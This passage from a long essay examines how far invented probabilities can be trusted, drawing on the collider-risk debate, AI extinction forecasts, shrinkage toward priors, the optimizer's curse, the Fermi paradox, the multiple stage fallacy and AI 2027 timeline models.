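Yudkowsky also objects that putting a number on one case hides the general rule involved. He would rather debate whether to ban physics experiments whenever the arguments for their safety are less than certain. People who consider the rule are more likely to think of past experiments and of everything else it would forbid. Mangano angrily made the same point after the talk, saying he could apply the 1 in 1,000 "to everything". Ord answered that it applied only to experiments that threaten human survival, but he could not think of another example when Bailey asked for one.

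A better answer, given in the paper, is that dropping a pencil might conceivably destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and the two chances cancel because neither has a plausible mechanism. The collider is different because physicists had at least described ways it could do harm. One of Yudkowsky's readers looked for an offsetting chance there too, asking how likely it was that knowledge gained from the collider would one day *prevent* a catastrophe. That chance is just as hard to estimate and should also be counted.

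Calculating the risk of the rule as well as the single case addresses this objection. If a society allows a thousand experiments, each with an independent one in a million chance of disaster, its total risk is about one in a thousand. Someone who would accept one such experiment might hesitate over a policy of accepting them all.

His remaining objection is that the numbers give the false impression that another physics paper could change the decision. Once people accept "the analysis could be wrong, and who knows what happens then", no analysis can remove the worry. He suspected that the figures would have been the same whatever physicists had published, and he put the probability of this at 75%, although his essay argues against invented numbers of this kind.

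Ord and colleagues reply that a further argument can reduce the worry but not remove it. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The collider's main safety paper combined three arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes would decay, that those that didn't would be unable to shed their electric charge, and that even stable, neutral ones would grow too slowly to matter. If the three arguments were independent and each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all were flawed would be one in a billion. They share some physics, so the true figure should be higher. Ord and colleagues call the combination significantly stronger than its parts, but they grant a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flaw only "for the sake of argument". They never explain how the three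 arguments affected that number, so Yudkowsky's suspicion was at least partly right.

### Would the number have been different?

His last objection suggests a test for any invented probability: would the person have given a different number if the evidence had been different? Bayes' theorem shows why this matters to a listener. After hearing someone state a number n, the listener's odds should become:

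new odds of X = old odds of X × P(they say n | X) / P(they say n | not X)

Suppose it rains on one day in four, so the odds of rain are 1 to 3, and a forecaster is seven times as likely to say "70%" before a wet day as before a dry one. When she says it, the odds rise to 7 to 3, or 70%. Now suppose a speaker would say "one in a million" about the collider whether it was dangerous or safe. The two probabilities in the fraction are then equal, so the fraction is 1 and the listener has no reason to change their mind.

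The retraction rate partly passes this test. It would have been different if journals had retracted more papers, but it is the same 1 in 1,000 for a good safety paper and a bad one. It is a reasonable starting estimate, as long as the person adjusts it after learning how good the particular paper is. The estimated chance of disaster given a flaw does worse, because it's hard to name any observation that led Ord to choose 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 100,000.

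A number that fails the test could still be right by luck, and stating it may help the person who does so. Some of Yudkowsky's readers argued that people who refuse to multiply still have a sense of what the product is. Someone who worries about the collider has feelings about how likely the papers are to be wrong, how likely the world is to end if they are, and how likely it is to end at all. If the world can end only through a flaw in the papers, the third probability should be the product of the first two, but people can't multiply feelings and probably end up with too high a number. One reader thought it better to make up the two factors and multiply them than to make up the answer.

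Hanson is right that writing down the factors behind an estimate can expose a contradiction. But the calculated answer is only as good as those factors, and Yudkowsky would add that three numbers based on feeling can agree with each other and still be inaccurate.

### Probabilities of an AI catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply the same argument to estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause human extinction. They see three ways in which a forecaster could justify such a number to a sceptic. The first is to use past cases, as an insurer uses the accidents of similar drivers, but nothing resembling extinction by AI has happened. The second is to combine observations with theory, as astronomers do when they work out how often large asteroids strike from the frequency of small impacts, but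 no comparable theory covers the development and control of AI. The only one left is the forecaster's own judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

They point to a months-long tournament in 2022 in which AI experts and *superforecasters*, people trained in forecasting methods that have worked well in geopolitics, tried to persuade each other. The median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among the AI experts and 0.38% among the superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph. Few participants changed their minds, even though the organisers paid for successful persuasion. By the test above this is a bad sign, because it suggests the numbers depended more on participants' prior beliefs than on anything they learned during the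 tournament.

A good forecasting record would be another reason to trust a number, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that records are almost no help in judging forecasts of rare events. They compare a forecaster who always knows the true probability with one who also knows it but never goes below 1%, and calculate that it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to show reliably which is better. That figure assumes the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answer the same ones, luck on the ordinary questions affects both scores equally, and roughly 80,000 forecasts are enough. A more direct check needs even fewer. If someone gives 300 independent events a 1% chance each and none happens, the forecasts were probably too high, since that would occur only 5% of the time if they were right. But nobody has 300 events comparable to human extinction, so the objection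 rests on the lack of similar cases rather than on the scoring.

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor object to a government restricting people's freedom because of a number that it can't explain to them. They say they largely agree with Alexander that unique events can have probabilities, and they don't object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions. Critics sometimes treat their claim as broader than this. Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), a podcast episode, accused them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning.

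Hickman (2024), who works at the forecasting website Metaculus, responds in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that probabilities are useful for policy even for events of this kind. She argues that they let the public see who is consistently right about AI progress, and that they can be used alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones for much the same reason, but they doubt that skill at forecasting milestones carries over to extinction, just as nobody would believe a good election forecaster who announced, without evidence, that aliens were about to land.

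A better reply is that a government has to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares the case to that of the engineers who warned NASA before the space shuttle Challenger exploded. They had no large statistical trials either, and doing nothing was one of the options. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay noted that they are confident restricting AI development would probably *increase* the risk, and said it's hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help across a range of estimates and do good even if the risk is negligible. The reader agreed, and asked that the policies also do good if the risk is high. A government doesn't need an estimate if such policies exist. But if the best policy for a 10% risk is a bad one for a 0.01% risk, a government that refuses to estimate the risk will still act as if it had chosen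 one of those numbers.

Another reader pointed out that a government judging a policy has to compare P(X | policy) with P(X | no policy). Even a correct overall probability of catastrophe doesn't provide this comparison, because it mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond to it. For asteroids, P(X | no policy) is fairly clear, since it is the chance of an impact if nobody tries to deflect the asteroid. For AI, it's difficult to say what "no policy" would mean, because companies already work on making their systems controllable as part of making a product.

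Narayanan and Kapoor have since set out the view of AI behind their scepticism. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the idea that it is a separate, potentially superintelligent species. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they add that "normal" does not mean predictable, and that it's hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. A follow-up to the 2022 tournament had also traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. If so, a probability of extinction may reflect the forecaster's general outlook more than any evidence on AI.

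In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, set off the latest round of the dispute by writing on X that AI could kill all humans and that "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade". He gave no calculation for the figure. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objected that the 10% "sounds scientific" and lends authority to a wild claim. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocked the practice of making up a number because there are too many considerations to keep in one's head. Yet Hubinger had marked the figure as his own opinion and claimed no precision for it. Shendruk quoted him correctly but a few lines later wrongly described his claim as a chance of destruction "by 2030".

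### What a label can fix

An author can answer some of these objections by saying what kind of number it is. If Ord offers one in a million only to show that a possible mistake can matter more than the calculated risk, the source of his two factors doesn't matter, because many other values would illustrate the same point. Yudkowsky would have little to object to, since he accepts the argument without numbers. The break-even value of 0.15% is equally safe as long as it is stated with its conditions. Two careless journalists are too little evidence of how often readers drop such conditions, and experiments would be needed to find out.

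Labelling a number as a guess helps much less when the author means it as a forecast. "I made this up, but I think the chance is one in a million" is honest, but the listener learns nothing about the collider if the speaker would have said the same whatever the physicists had found. The label also doesn't protect the person doing the calculation. If Yudkowsky is right that a fielder's feeling for where the ball will land is better than the probabilities he turns it into, he will still drop the ball after admitting that those probabilities are guesses. And people who lose some freedom because of a forecast can ask for the reasons behind it, but "this is only my judgement" doesn't give any.

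It would help if forecasters said which evidence would have changed their number, and by how much. Ord could have said that one more independent safety argument would lower his estimate of the chance of a flaw from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. Yudkowsky could then have disputed that figure, or held him to it when the next paper came out.

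## The middle view: calculate, but do not simply adopt the result

On the middle view, a calculation from assumed inputs is worth doing, but its result should only partly determine what one believes. Yudkowsky recommended making up probabilities as an exercise, three years after advising people not to make them up. His advice became known as "do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut". Karnofsky defends a more exact version, which includes a rule for how much weight to give the result.

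### Burning the math

Yudkowsky seems to have given the advice in conversation in the summer of 2011. The earliest written version is a comment from that October on the rationality forum LessWrong, in a thread called *Amanda Knox: post mortem*. An Italian court had just acquitted Knox, an American student, of murder. The commenter, bentarm, recalled the method as listing the facts on each side, giving each a number for how strongly it points one way, then burning the paper and going with your gut. Yudkowsky replied that this was "a better summary of what I said than what I actually said".

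LessWrong's *Do the math, then burn the math and go with your gut*, a history of the phrase, quotes a passage from Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel that explains what the calculation is for. Harry wonders whether the dark wizard Voldemort is really dead, because a magical mark Voldemort made has not faded. To weigh this evidence, Harry asks how likely the mark would be to last if Voldemort *were* dead, and realises that it isn't very unlikely. If the chance is 50%, for example, the mark at most doubles the odds that Voldemort is alive. A rough number is enough to show that the evidence is weak, but Harry doesn't trust the final answer, because his pieces of evidence depend on each other in ways he can't work out.

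The economist Alfred Marshall gave similar advice in a letter of 1906. He told a colleague to translate the mathematics into English, illustrate it with examples that matter in real life, and then burn the mathematics. If he couldn't find such examples, he burned the English too, which he said he did often. Marshall's readers therefore still had an argument they could check, whereas a person who goes with their gut may have nothing to show anyone.

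Without a written calculation, it can be hard to tell where an estimate went wrong. In 2009, members of the forum gave probabilities of Knox's guilt that ranged from 0 to 99%. Bentarm said 5%, and explained two years later that she "just felt" innocent and that he had "very little idea what 5% probability feels like". The verdict can be used to score his estimate, but not to find which fact he misjudged if he was wrong. If no event will settle a question, such as which of two charities does more good, the estimate can't even be scored. One can keep the written calculation and still decide by feeling.

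### How far to pull a result back

In GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky argues that it is a mistake to take at face value a very rough estimate of how much good a charitable programme does per dollar, because this ignores what we knew before making the estimate. People often justify doing so by saying that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high.

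He compares a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars to one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people would trust the second more. The website BeerAdvocate handled the same problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to every beer, each at the site's average of 3.66 stars. With that rule, the first restaurant scores 3.97 and the second 4.70. The choice of ten is arbitrary, but even one imaginary review would put the second restaurant ahead.

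Most calculations don't come with a number of reviews, so the general method uses variances instead. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread.) Suppose that before calculating you expect a value of m, and that true values typically vary around m with variance τ². This is your *prior*. Your calculation gives x, with an error of variance σ² that is as likely to be positive as negative. You then move from m towards x by some fraction w:

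adjusted estimate = m + w(x − m)

If the errors of the prior and the calculation are independent, the average squared error of the adjusted estimate is:

(1 − w)²τ² + w²σ²

This is the formula used earlier for averaging a gut feeling with a calculation, except that the prior replaces the gut feeling. It is smallest when:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The weight on the calculation is the prior variance divided by the sum of the two variances. If the prior and the errors both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Pulling the result toward the prior mean in this way is called *shrinkage*.

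Suppose the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the calculated result is 10.

| Standard deviation of the calculation's error | Weight on the calculation | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 8 |
| 1 | 50% | 5 |
| 3 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |

With an error of 3, nine-tenths of the apparent benefit disappears, although the calculation was as likely to be too low as too high.

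Karnofsky uses the same formula against Pascal's mugging. If a stranger promises a benefit of X and the error in that figure is as large as X, the adjusted estimate is X/(X² + 1). A promise of 10 is then worth about 0.1 and a promise of 1,000 only about 0.001, so the stranger gains nothing by promising more. But a larger promise can always offset a fixed discount, as with the cult.

However, this result depends largely on the normal prior. With a standard deviation of 1, a true value above 10 has a probability of about one in 10²³, so the prior practically rules out large benefits before the stranger speaks. Toby Ord agreed in a comment on the essay that estimates need adjusting toward a prior, but denied that this kind of distribution suits such cases. With a prior that gives extreme values more probability, a larger promise could still be worth more.

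### Why the best-looking option disappoints

Shrinkage is most needed when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, imagine three options that are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates the value of each, with normally distributed errors that have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so an analyst who picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that much. None of the estimates is biased on its own, but the highest one is more likely than the others to be too high.

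The curse weakens if one option is much better than the rest. When the true values are 1 apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. When they are 3 apart, the figures are 98% and 0.07. The original paper reported an average disappointment of only 0.22 for a gap of 1. After a consultant noticed that something was wrong, Smith and Winkler traced the error to their simulation, as they explain in *Correction to: “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007).

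The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the problem is a naive estimate of the choice's value that is too high, not a bad choice. That is true if all the options are equally uncertain, because shrinkage then leaves their order unchanged. If some are more uncertain than others, shrinkage can change the order, and the option with the highest estimate may be a bad choice. Suppose a donor compares ten well-studied projects with ten speculative ones. The true values in both groups have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, but the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the well-studied projects and 2 for the speculative ones. On average, the best-looking speculative project has an estimate of 3.4 and a true value of 0.7, while the best-looking well-studied project has an estimate of 1.7 and a true value of 1.4.

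Measured results have the same problem. *Valuing Winners* (Berman and colleagues, 2026) develops corrections for randomised experiments in which somebody picks the treatment that did best. An experimenter can at least estimate the size of the errors from the data, while a person who invented the inputs has to guess it.

### One chain of reasoning or several

GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014) extends Karnofsky's argument to cases where nobody can state a prior or an error variance. *Sequence thinking* means making a best guess at each step in a single model and accepting the conclusion. *Cluster thinking* means considering a decision from several perspectives, which may include a calculation, and limiting the influence of any perspective that is very uncertain.

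Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one whose research might make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker estimates the lives saved per dollar by each, then cuts the first estimate by 50% twice to allow for doubts. She cuts the second by 95%, 75%, 80% and 95% in turn, which leaves one eight-thousandth of it. But the space charity still comes out ahead if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times the other's, which is easy to reach by counting people who might live on other planets.

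A cluster thinker would count that result as one point for the space charity and weigh it against expert opinion and the better record of charities like the first. If an argument is uncertain enough, he gives its conclusion no more weight when it is that one cause is 100,000 times better than another than when it is that the cause is 10 times better. Shrinkage can produce a similar limit. In the formula for the stranger's promise, the adjusted estimate never rises above 0.5, whatever X is.

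One of Karnofsky's reasons is that guessed inputs are intuitions too. Someone who guesses the value of colonising space is still relying on intuition, and it may be less reliable than their intuition about the choice as a whole. He also imagines a drunk person who has thought of a good argument for jumping from a height. Giving the argument less weight because they are drunk won't help much, since they have to choose the weight with the same impaired judgement. A firm limit on how much any strange argument can influence them is safer.

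The limit also has a drawback, since one option may be 100,000 times better than another. A commenter on the 2011 essay argued that charities plausibly differ by many orders of magnitude and that unquantified judgement often misses this. Karnofsky partly agrees. He uses chains of reasoning to explore a question and find new ideas, then cluster thinking to make the final choice, and he thinks chains of reasoning are in shorter supply than cluster thinking.

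A cluster thinker can also count the same doubt twice. In GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, Karnofsky rejects the idea that once we have adjusted a probability for our doubts, we should act on it like any other. But if the adjustment was large enough, it already accounts for those doubts, so they don't justify further hesitation. GiveWell later made this argument itself in *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (2023). The researcher Noah Haber had proposed that it judge programmes by a pessimistic figure, such as the 20th percentile of the possible results. GiveWell replied that it had already reduced the uncertain inputs, so this would penalise the same programmes again.

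### The prior is an assumption too

Luke Muehlhauser, later a research analyst at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, called the Bayesian remedy "straightforward" in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. A former GiveWell analyst disagrees in Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer’s Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019). An organisation that has recorded many past estimates and the true values that followed can work out how much to shrink the next one. Charities almost never have such records, so they have to guess the prior and the error variance that the correction depends on.

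These guesses can change the result substantially. In the example where shrinkage turned 10 into 1, doubling the standard deviation of the prior gives 3.1 and halving it gives 0.27. David Barry, another commenter on Karnofsky's essay, started from a published figure of about $100 per life saved and assumed that it belonged to a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of 10,000, a typical charity spends about $4,500 per life saved. If they differ by a factor of 10, it spends $260. Barry later noticed that he should also have shrunk the $100. Dario Amodei, who worked out the mathematics for the essay, wrote in the comments that he meant it to show that unadjusted estimates mislead, and that the mathematics is much harder to use in a precise calculation.

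But someone who takes the 10 literally to avoid choosing a prior is also making an assumption. Giving the calculation 100% weight is right only if it has no error, or if enormous benefits and harms were as plausible beforehand as ordinary results. Hardly anyone believes either about a charity. We can therefore be fairly confident that a rough and surprisingly good result should be lowered, even if we don't know by how much.

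Karnofsky prefers to state his prior as an intuition, because a formula would include only the information he can name. Coverage Critic replies that anyone who really has a prior can draw it and calculate with it, even if they can't justify it, and that Karnofsky is describing ordinary good sense rather than Bayesian reasoning. Whether anyone can check the judgement matters more than what it is called. Karnofsky admits that people can appeal to their gut to justify a conclusion they already favour. And someone who calculates to overcome scope neglect, but then lets their gut decide, may still neglect scope.

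### When the calculation and the gut disagree

The size of the disagreement between a calculated result and the prior helps show whether one of them is wrong. With a prior standard deviation of 1 and an error of 3, a calculated result should usually fall within about 3.2 of the prior mean, since √(1 + 9) is 3.2. A result of 10 is more than three times that far away, which should happen about once in 640 calculations. More likely, the prior is too narrow or the calculation contains a mistake nobody allowed for. If so, the adjusted estimate of 1 combines two numbers, at least one of which is probably wrong, and it would be better to find out which.

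GiveWell gives the example of two programmes that seemed equally promising until one scored 20 in a model and the other scored 10. It would look for the inputs that cause the difference, ask whether each is plausible, and question the original intuition as well, rather than simply lower the 20 to 15.

Yudkowsky's example of choosing an apartment, which LessWrong also records, shows what such a search might find. Suppose one apartment costs $400 a month more than another but saves 30 hours of commuting. If the tenant values her time at $20 an hour, the more expensive apartment is better by $200, yet she still wants the cheaper one. If she realises that she likes reading on the train, so an hour of commuting costs her only $10, she should change the input. If she remembers that the more expensive apartment is above a noisy bar, which her calculation leaves out, she should change its structure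 by adding a term for noise. But if she finds that she had been comparing the rents and ignoring the commute, she should change her mind about the apartment.

Anyone who changes an input after seeing the result should have a reason that would still be good if the result had been welcome. GiveWell found such a reason in its model of mosquito nets. To account for insecticide resistance, the model reduced the nets' benefit by 59% in Chad but only 14% in neighbouring Nigeria. The tests behind these figures were so noisy that in many countries the results ranged from 0% to 100%. This noise makes it reasonable to move the two figures closer together, whichever country that favours.

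GiveWell's treatment of deworming is harder to check. One study found that treating children for worms raised their adult income by 10%, and GiveWell counts only 13% of that effect, or a 1.3% increase. It says nobody has replicated the result and the effect is implausibly large given the smaller effects on things like years of schooling. These are good reasons for a large cut, but they don't imply 13% rather than 5% or 30%. If the prior was centered on no effect, a weight of 13% means the study's error has a standard deviation about 2.6 times that of the prior. GiveWell doesn't use the formula, and it concedes that it can't tell whether the cut is the right size because nobody observes the true effect.

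When every input looks right but the result still seems wrong, the structure of the calculation may be at fault. If it leaves out a good or bad consequence, neither shrinking each input nor running a simulation that varies them all can make up for the omission. The intuition should give way if a search finds no such omission and the question is of a kind that people are known to judge badly, such as how much a hundredfold difference in scale matters.

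GiveWell recommends adjusting both the model and the intuition until they roughly agree. People may check results they dislike much more carefully than results they like, so that the model ends up matching their original intuition. The tenant can guard against this by writing down which apartment she prefers before she does the sum, noting her reason for each change, and checking the sum just as carefully when the result matches her preference.

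## How errors in the assumptions reach the result

An error in the computer's monthly failure rate led to a smaller error in the yearly figure, which can't exceed 100%. But many rough estimates are products of several guesses and have no such limit, so errors in the guesses can lead to larger errors in the result.

### When errors cancel and when they compound

Suppose someone who plans to open a café estimates its yearly sales by multiplying four guesses: how many people live nearby, what share of them will try the café, how many visits each will make in a year, and how much they will spend per visit. Doubling any one of these doubles the result. Since the errors multiply, it's easier to work with their logarithms, which add. On a scale of logarithms to base 2, a guess that is twice the true value has an error of +1, a guess that is half of it has an error of −1, and the error in the product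 is the sum of the four errors. The typical size of that sum follows from a standard rule:

variance of the total = sum of the variances + 2 × sum of the covariances

The covariance of two errors is positive if they tend to go in the same direction, negative if they tend to go in opposite directions, and zero if they are independent.

Suppose each guess is typically off by a factor of 2, which is a standard deviation of 1 on this scale. If the errors are independent, the total has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2, so the product is typically off by a factor of 2² = 4. Some of the errors cancel, as when the owner overestimates visits but underestimates spending. If all four guesses are always wrong in the same direction by the same factor, each of the six pairs of errors has a covariance of 1. The variance is then 4 + 2 × 6 × 1 = 16 and the standard deviation is 4, so the product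 is typically off by a factor of 2⁴ = 16.

A direct estimate that is typically off by a factor of 10 is less accurate than the first calculation and more accurate than the second. The calculation and the direct estimate are equally accurate when the correlation between each pair of errors is about 0.59. The correlation may well be higher if the owner is hopeful about the whole project, since the same hope affects all four guesses. Adding more factors does less harm than correlation does. With independent errors, the calculation would need eleven factors, each typically off by 2, to be as inaccurate as the direct estimate.

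Errors in the same direction can also cancel when one estimate is divided by another. If a charity worker overestimates a district's population by a factor of two, she may double her estimates of both the cost of a vaccination programme and the lives it will save, but the ratio between them will stay the same. The covariance between the two errors is subtracted, instead of added, in calculating the uncertainty of a ratio.

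One bad guess can add more error to the result than all the others together. If the café owner's guess about visits is typically off by a factor of 10 and the other three by a factor of 2, and the errors are independent, the product is typically off by a factor of about 13. Finding the exact values of the other three would reduce that only to 10. Improving the guess about visits until it is typically off by a factor of 3 would reduce it to about 5.

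### Why an average input can give the wrong answer

Putting the average of an uncertain input into the formula can mislead, as it did with the optimist's beliefs about the computer. Suppose the monthly failure rate is equally likely to be 1%, 5% or 20%. The chance of a failure within a year is then 11%, 46% or 93%, which averages 50%. Using the average monthly rate of 8.7% gives 66% instead.

The 8.7% average is correct, and it is also the correct chance of a breakdown in the first month. The error comes from the yearly formula, which rises steeply at low rates and then flattens out. Compared with 66%, a rate of 20% adds 27 percentage points to the yearly chance, while a rate of 1% takes away 55. If the formula were a straight line, the gains and losses would balance and the two methods would agree.

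The difference grows with time. Over five years, averaging the results for the three rates gives a 20% chance that the computer never breaks, nearly all of it from the possibility that the rate is 1%. Someone who uses the average rate of 8.7% gets only 0.4%, because they have unintentionally ruled out the possibility that the computer is reliable.

### The empty galaxy

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that this mistake is behind a well-known puzzle. In 1950 the physicist Enrico Fermi asked why we see no sign of other civilisations. The galaxy has so many stars that even a small chance of intelligent life around each one seems to imply that there should be plenty of it.

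Their simplest example multiplies nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star. It assumes we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely. The average of each is 0.1, and multiplying the nine averages gives one in a billion. At that rate, a galaxy of 100 billion stars would have 100 civilisations on average, and the chance of finding none would be about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

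Sandberg and colleagues then ran a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a computer repeatedly picks a random value for every input and calculates the result. The galaxy was empty in 21% of the runs, because a few unusually low factors are enough to make an empty galaxy likely. The expected number of civilisations is still 100, but a minority of runs with very large numbers pulls that average far above the median of about 9.

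For the real question, they used the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to the number of years a detectable civilisation lasts. Published estimates of the number of such civilisations in our galaxy range from 0.0003 to 100 million, and 64% exceed 100. The team randomly combined published values for each factor, then repeated the calculation with distributions they chose to reflect what scientists know.

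| Source of the inputs | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance we are alone in the galaxy | Chance we are alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published values, recombined | 53 million | 100 | 30% | 10% |
| Distributions chosen by Sandberg and colleagues | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% | 38% |

These probabilities do not yet take into account that we have seen nobody. The second row has a mean of 27 million but a better than even chance that we are alone, so reporting only the mean would be very misleading. This could happen even if every number in the old calculations was reasonable, because using one value for each factor treated every factor as certain.

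Each distribution is also an assumption, and these results depend mostly on one of them. Sandberg and colleagues assumed a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude for the rate at which life begins on a suitable planet. They argue that chemists know too little about the first steps to justify a narrower range. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude and no other changes, the 52% for the galaxy would fall to about 30%, and the 38% for the observable universe to about 1%. The conclusion that an empty galaxy should not surprise us therefore holds even with a much narrower range, but the claim about the whole observable universe depends on accepting an extremely wide one.

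They also treated the seven factors as independent. They checked two possible links between them, life spreading from planet to planet and radiation bursts that sterilise many planets at once, and found that these had a modest effect.

### Six stages of doom

Giving each input a distribution doesn't help if the formula is wrong. In August 2015, "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", an article by the statistician Nate Silver, gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination for president. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Silver listed six stages Trump would have to survive, from the early free-for-all through Iowa and New Hampshire to the endgame, and gave him at best a 50% chance at each. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1.6%.

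The result depends heavily on the figure for each step. Raising the probability of each of six steps from 70% to 80% raises the result from 12% to 26%. Few people could say with confidence whether a candidate's chance of surviving a stage of a campaign is 50% or 70%, but over six stages, using 70% instead of 50% makes the result more than seven times as large.

By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the other two, while bettors on prediction markets put the chance at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky used the case to illustrate a mistake that he thinks people often make when they list the steps to an outcome, give each a probability and multiply. He breaks the mistake into three errors.

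The most important error is to give each step the probability it seems to have at the outset instead of its probability *given that all the earlier steps have succeeded*. Suppose there was one chance in three that Trump was a strong candidate, who would pass any stage 90% of the time, and two chances in three that he was a weak one, who would pass 30% of the time. Averaging over the two possibilities gives 50% for every stage, the figure Silver used. But each success makes it more likely that he is the strong candidate, so if he keeps winning, his chance rises from 50% at the first stage to 66%, 79%, 86%, 89% and 90% at the next five. Multiplying these six numbers gives 18% for the nomination, about eleven times the 1.6% that comes from using 50% throughout. After four successes, his chance of passing the last two stages is 79%, close to the markets' estimate.

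Later stages also became easier for reasons that had nothing to do with Trump's strength. According to the Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, by January 2016 he had lasted long enough for the party's nomination rules to tilt the contest toward him. To account for this, Silver would have had to imagine Trump still ahead in January and work out how the rules would affect the race from there. Yudkowsky thinks people find this hard even when they know they should do it, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.

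Another error is to leave out alternative routes. If a plan has a 50% chance of getting a permit, and a 60% chance of managing without one if the permit is refused, it has an 80% chance of getting past the permit stage, not 50%. Yudkowsky doesn't think this error contributed much to Silver's estimate.

The remaining error comes from people's reluctance to give probabilities near 0% or 100%. Suppose someone divides a step with a 90% chance of success into three equal parts. Each part should have a chance of about 97%, but many people would feel overconfident saying so and might say 80%. The estimate for the whole step would then fall to 51%, although its actual chance hasn't changed. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that listing more ways for something to happen can likewise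 make it look too likely. Someone who lists six independent ways in which a disaster could happen, and gives each 20% because they are reluctant to go lower, gets a 74% chance of disaster.

Several readers objected to calling the method a fallacy, since the arithmetic is correct for any number of steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

One of them had taken part in a large forecasting project and reported that its best forecasters routinely broke questions down this way. The sharpest dispute was over a calculation by the blogger Jeff Kaufman. He had multiplied about thirty probabilities to judge whether it was worth paying for cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them. Yudkowsky called the calculation an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* that he had wanted cryonics to work and that,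 before building the model, he had set the probability at which he would sign up. He thinks listing the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go more smoothly than they do.

Kaufman defends his estimate against the charge of bias but doesn't address the problem of conditioning. Another reader noted that his figures gave only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If that happened, it would probably be for a reason that also made later revival more likely, such as cryonics having become large and popular. With thirty steps, there are many such connections to keep in mind.

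It is also unclear how wrong Silver's 2% was, because a single nomination can't refute it. *Multiple stage fallacy* allows that a low probability might have been right in advance, and places the error in the 25% chance Silver implied Trump would have after passing four stages. Silver was more critical of the original figure, writing in a May 2016 article that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate (quoted in *We didn’t just get unlucky*, 2016). A 10% or 15% chance overall corresponds to about 70% per stage.

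### A growth curve that reaches infinity

The assumed shape of a trend can matter even more than the steps in a chain. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described month by month how artificial intelligence might surpass human abilities in 2027. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, though their medians were somewhat later. They also published a model of when a company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any programming task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply.

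The simpler version of the model extends a trend in *time horizons*. A system has an 80% time horizon of one hour if it succeeds at 80% of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that time horizons were doubling at a fairly steady rate. The forecasters gave a little under half of their probability to something faster, a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. With their central estimate of 4.5 months for the first doubling, the time needed for *all* future doublings is:

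4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. A physicist who writes as titotal objected to this in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), because it means a superhuman coder arrives within 45 months no matter where the curve starts or what time horizon the coder needs. The table uses one forecaster's requirement, a time horizon of ten years of work (about 20,000 hours), and leaves out the further speed-up the model adds as AI helps with research.

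| Time horizon at the start | Steady doubling every 4.5 months | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes (the model's figure) | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

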